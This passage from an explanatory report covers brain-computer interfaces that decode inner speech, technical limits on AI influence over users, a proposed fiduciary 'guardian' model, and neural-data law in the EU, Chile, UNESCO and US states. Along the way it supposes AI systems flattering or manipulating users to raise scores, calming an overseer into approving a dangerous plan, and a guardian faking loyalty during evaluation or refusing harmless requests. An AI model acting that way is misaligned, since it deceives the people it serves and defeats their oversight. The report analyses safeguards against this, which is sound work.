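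These sentences came from the researchers, so the participants were imagining them deliberately. To look for inner speech that nobody had asked for, Kunz and colleagues used tasks that people often do by talking to themselves:

- **Remembering arrows.** One woman memorized three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. While she waited, activity in a speech area revealed each direction better than chance. It did not when she had to remember a single arrow or the shape of a line, which suggests that she was silently reciting the directions. A second participant showed a weaker effect.
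- **Counting shapes.** Two people counted shapes of a particular color on a crowded grid. A decoder limited to number words produced numbers that tended to rise as they counted.
- **Thinking in words.** The same two people thought about things like a favorite movie quote. The decoder produced an average of 22 words for one and 9 for the other, compared with 6 and 5 when they tried to clear their minds.

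The researchers could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought. Most of the text from the last task was gibberish, and they withheld it partly to protect the participants' privacy. But a decoder trained only on attempted speech picked up imagined sentences better than chance in all three people tested. A device could therefore reveal some inner speech even if its designers never meant it to read any.

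### Retraining the decoder and adding a keyword

Kunz and colleagues tried two ways of preventing leaks of inner speech. One, for implants that decode attempted speech, was to train the decoder on inner speech labeled as silence. This can work because trying to speak changes the average activity in the motor cortex, even in a man who could move only his eyes. On stored recordings, the retrained decoder still decoded attempted speech well and rarely produced anything during inner speech. The researchers have not tested it in live use.

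Researchers added a mental password to an implant that decodes inner speech, so that it produced text only after detecting the password. They chose "chittychittybangbang", which people are unlikely to think by accident. One woman tested it on 80 sentences, half of them with the password, and it responded correctly to all but one (98.75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 93.2% to almost 100%). If it wrongly unlocked for 1.25% of private sentences, someone who silently formed 1,000 a day would reveal about 12 of them.

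Both methods prevent accidental leaks, but neither removes inner speech from the recordings. The software has to keep analyzing inner speech to detect the password, and anyone with the raw data could train another decoder that doesn't require the password. The protection is stronger if the decoder runs on a device that neither the AI nor the manufacturer can alter remotely.

A password lets people choose what to tell an AI about their values, but that may not differ much from what they would type. Donoso hoped to learn from hesitation and other signals that people don't deliberately express, which a strict lock would block. Unlocking the device for a fixed session would keep some of the benefit, but the AI could test messages on people during the session.

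| Limit | Stimulating the brain | Testing messages | Changing the user to raise a score | Cost to value learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only hardware | Blocked | Possible | Possible through messages | None |
| Decoding on the device | Possible | Possible, but slower if scores arrive late | Possible | Small, or large if scores arrive late |
| Ceilings on stimulation | Large doses blocked, small ones possible | Possible | Possible | None |
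| Off switch | Blocked once the user presses it | Blocked once the user presses it | Blocked once the user presses it | None until the user presses it |
| Password or retraining | Possible | Harder using inner speech, possible using other signals | Possible | Loses signals people don't mean to send |

Combining these limits would work better than relying on any one of them. For example, a read-only device that decoded signals locally and delayed releasing its scores could not stimulate the brain. The delay would also slow an AI's attempts to test which messages score well, though it could still learn over months that flattery does.

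### Fiduciary AI

Another approach is to require the AI itself to act in its user's interests. In law, a fiduciary is someone, such as a lawyer, who must put a client's interests first because the client depends on them and can't easily check their work. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proposed in July 2025 that AI models connected to a brain should have similar duties. A duty of loyalty would forbid them to put profit or a third party's interests above the user's. A duty of care would require thorough testing and respect for the user's own decisions. A duty of confidentiality would limit what they could share.

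In the proposed design, one model decodes brain activity and suggests actions, and a separate guardian model checks each action or data transfer against written rules. In the example of a paralyzed person with a robotic arm, the guardian would let the arm use early, unconscious brain activity to become more responsive, but not to start moving before the person consciously intended to move it. The system would also check regularly whether its early predictions matched what the person went on to do. If they stopped matching, it would recalibrate to give conscious signals priority.

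To train the guardian, developers would have experts in ethics, medicine and law rate its decisions in simulated cases, such as an advertiser asking for a user's EEG. The guardian would also use inverse reinforcement learning to learn from how doctors and lawyers handle sensitive information. Developers would then check what it had learned against written principles.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing these systems with independent review boards, standard test scenarios, and testers who try to trick the system, and monitoring them for as long as someone uses the device. As an implant's sensors wear out, for instance, a model may fill in the missing signals, and at some point it would be making up what the user intended. An auditor could test loyalty by submitting the same brain recordings and the same request twice, changing only which company would profit, and checking whether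 the advice stays the same, as it should in a loyal system.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that the guardian they propose could fail in several ways. It might learn to look loyal during evaluation and behave differently afterward. It might refuse harmless requests, or an impostor might persuade it to release someone's data. It could also overrule people for their own good, so the researchers suggest that it usually warn users or ask them to reconsider instead of refusing. They also want protection in the hardware, because chips from different suppliers could be used to spy on the data or alter the results.

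A harder problem is that the guardian needs to know what is good for its user. If Ben wants a cigarette and also wants to quit, a duty of loyalty doesn't settle which wish the guardian should serve. Learning from doctors doesn't avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because doctors' behavior also fits many different goals. What loyalty requires is much clearer when someone else stands to gain. Telling a tobacco company when Ben's cravings are strongest would be disloyal whichever wish matters more. The proposal therefore seems better suited to stopping companies from exploiting users than to correcting an AI that has misunderstood them.

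Bhattacharjee and colleagues also drafted an amendment to California's privacy law that would make these duties binding on any business that processes neural data. The business would have to avoid conflicts of interest, test for manipulation by AI, and explain important decisions. This would go further than most laws on neural interfaces, which cover who may collect, keep or sell brain recordings. Those laws don't cover influence, meaning what someone may do to another person's brain or choices, whatever data they use.

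### The European ban on harmful manipulation

The European Union's AI Act contains the most developed rule on influence. Recital 29, which explains the rule's purpose, describes AI systems that impair people's free choice in ways they don't notice or can't resist. It adds that this "could be facilitated, for example, by machine-brain interfaces or virtual reality" because these technologies allow more control over which stimuli reach a person.

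Recitals guide interpretation but do not ban anything themselves. The ban is in Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025. It covers an AI system only if all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- It aims to distort someone's behavior, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
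- The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break this rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company can break the rule without intending the harm. This matters for preference tampering because a system could learn in training to manipulate people without anyone planning it.

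The harm requirement narrows the ban a lot. A game that secretly made players like certain faces more, as Shibata's neurofeedback did, would probably be legal unless the change led to serious harm. The ban would be more likely to apply to an AI that calmed its overseer until he approved a dangerous plan, because harm to other people counts. But someone would have to discover the influence and prove that it changed the decision. The threat of a fine affects only the company, so it would help against a misaligned AI only if it made the company build a safer system.

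Recital 29 allows for lawful medical treatment, such as therapy that a patient has explicitly agreed to. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers some brain stimulators even when sold for non-medical purposes. Its list includes those that use electrical currents or magnetic or electromagnetic fields, but not those that use ultrasound.

The AI Act also bans AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. This might prevent a European AI company from using EEG to measure its overseers' unease, unless the safety exception covers efforts to make AI systems safer.

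### Chile's constitution and UNESCO's recommendation

In 2021, Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. The amendment requires that technology respect people's physical and mental integrity, and that the law protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. It therefore covers both influencing the brain and using data from it, but leaves the details to legislation.

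The Chilean Supreme Court applied the amendment in August 2023, in a case brought by Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for it. Girardi had bought an EEG headset from the US company Emotiv, which kept his recordings on its servers and did not let him export them without a paid license. The court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to review the device. The ruling showed that a general constitutional right can bind a foreign company. But Girardi's complaint was about data, so it is less clear how the court would treat a device that changed someone's decisions.

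UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and transparency in the use of neural data, warns against using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity, and advises against non-medical use by children. It also recommends that governments regulate products that might influence behavior or encourage addiction. The Recommendation is not legally binding, so any effect depends on the laws governments pass.

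### State laws in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. As Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive uses of brain data, but only case by case, and it can't directly regulate medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration oversees.

In the US, Colorado and California passed neural data laws in 2024, Connecticut and Montana in 2025, and Vermont in 2026, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*. Delaware became the sixth state on September 2, 2026, when its governor signed House Bill 380. WilmerHale's *Delaware Adds New Requirements for Sensitive Data, Third-Party Contracts* (2026) reports that the bill's new restrictions on sensitive data take effect on January 1, 2027. Companies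 will need people's consent to process neural data, according to Delaware News. The bill also narrows an exemption for data about employees.

These laws differ in what they protect. Colorado's covers neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people. It might not cover a company that studied brain signals to learn what persuades its customers. California's covers signals from the whole nervous system but excludes information inferred from other sources, while Connecticut's covers only the central nervous system. Morrison & Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026) found that new bills differ in similar ways, and Cooley (2026) found that most of these bills would require companies to get consent before processing neural data.

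Requiring consent helps people who don't want a company to have their recordings, but it does much less for people who agree to share them with a helpful chatbot without realizing that it is learning how to persuade them.

Vermont came closest to restricting the use of BCIs to influence people. The version of its bill that passed the House defined "consciousness bypass" as a form of manipulation using neurotechnology (Vermont General Assembly, 2026). The bill banned using a BCI to bypass conscious decision-making without specific written consent, according to Morrison & Foerster. The final law, *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026), has no such ban. It recognizes a right to protection from unauthorized manipulation of brain activity but doesn't define the terms or set penalties. A state advisory council must recommend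 definitions and further protections by January 15, 2027.

In August 2026, companies, lawmakers and unions in California were also competing to shape the rules on brain data in the workplace, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* By November, Morrison & Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* was describing the state as breaking new ground in regulating the collection of neural data in AI workplace surveillance. Such rules could matter for people who oversee AI systems, because they may find it hard to refuse a headset their employer wants them to wear.

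### The MIND Act

The U.S. Congress' *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025* (2025), known as the MIND Act, is a federal bill that three Democratic senators introduced on September 29, 2025. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. It is still a proposal and will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

The bill (U.S. Congress, 2025) would give the FTC a year to study neural data and recommend rules, but it would not regulate private companies directly. The FTC would have to consider whether to ban some uses even when people consent, such as those designed to manipulate behavior, and how to assess harm when companies combine brain data with AI. It would also compare local and cloud processing of the data.

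Only federal agencies would face binding limits. After the FTC's report, the White House would have 180 days to write guidance and 60 more to make it binding, and agencies would have another year to comply. If each step took the full time allowed, the limits would take effect about 32 months after the bill became law.

The privacy group EPIC warns that another federal bill, the SECURE Data Act, would override state privacy laws such as Delaware's and prevent states from strengthening them.

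| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Covers data | Covers influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | In force | No | Yes, if significant harm is likely |
| Chile's constitution | In force | Yes | Yes, in general terms |
| UNESCO recommendation | Adopted, not binding | Yes | Yes, as advice |
| Colorado, California, Connecticut and Montana | In force | Yes | No |
| Delaware | Signed, new restrictions start in January 2027 | Yes | No |
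| Vermont | In force | As a right without penalties | As a right without penalties |
| MIND Act | Bill before Congress | Would order a study | Would order a study |

### Systems outside these rules

A chatbot that persuades people through conversation alone collects no neural data, so laws on neural data don't apply to it. The EU ban doesn't apply either if the chatbot argues openly or causes no significant harm. Yet the best evidence that AI can change people's opinions comes from conversation.

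Laws on neural data also protect only the people whose brains a company records. If a company tested messages on a small panel of consenting volunteers and then sent the most effective one to millions of other people, it would have no neural data from those recipients for the laws to protect. A program that estimates surprise from pupil size could also serve some of the same purposes as an EEG headset without meeting California's definition of neural data.

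The AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, and most research and testing done before a system goes on the market or into service. An AI company could therefore train a model on its staff's brain signals, with their consent, and the model could begin to influence them before the ban applied. Their protection would then depend mainly on the company's choices, such as whether to use read-only hardware and whether someone outside the experiment could stop it.
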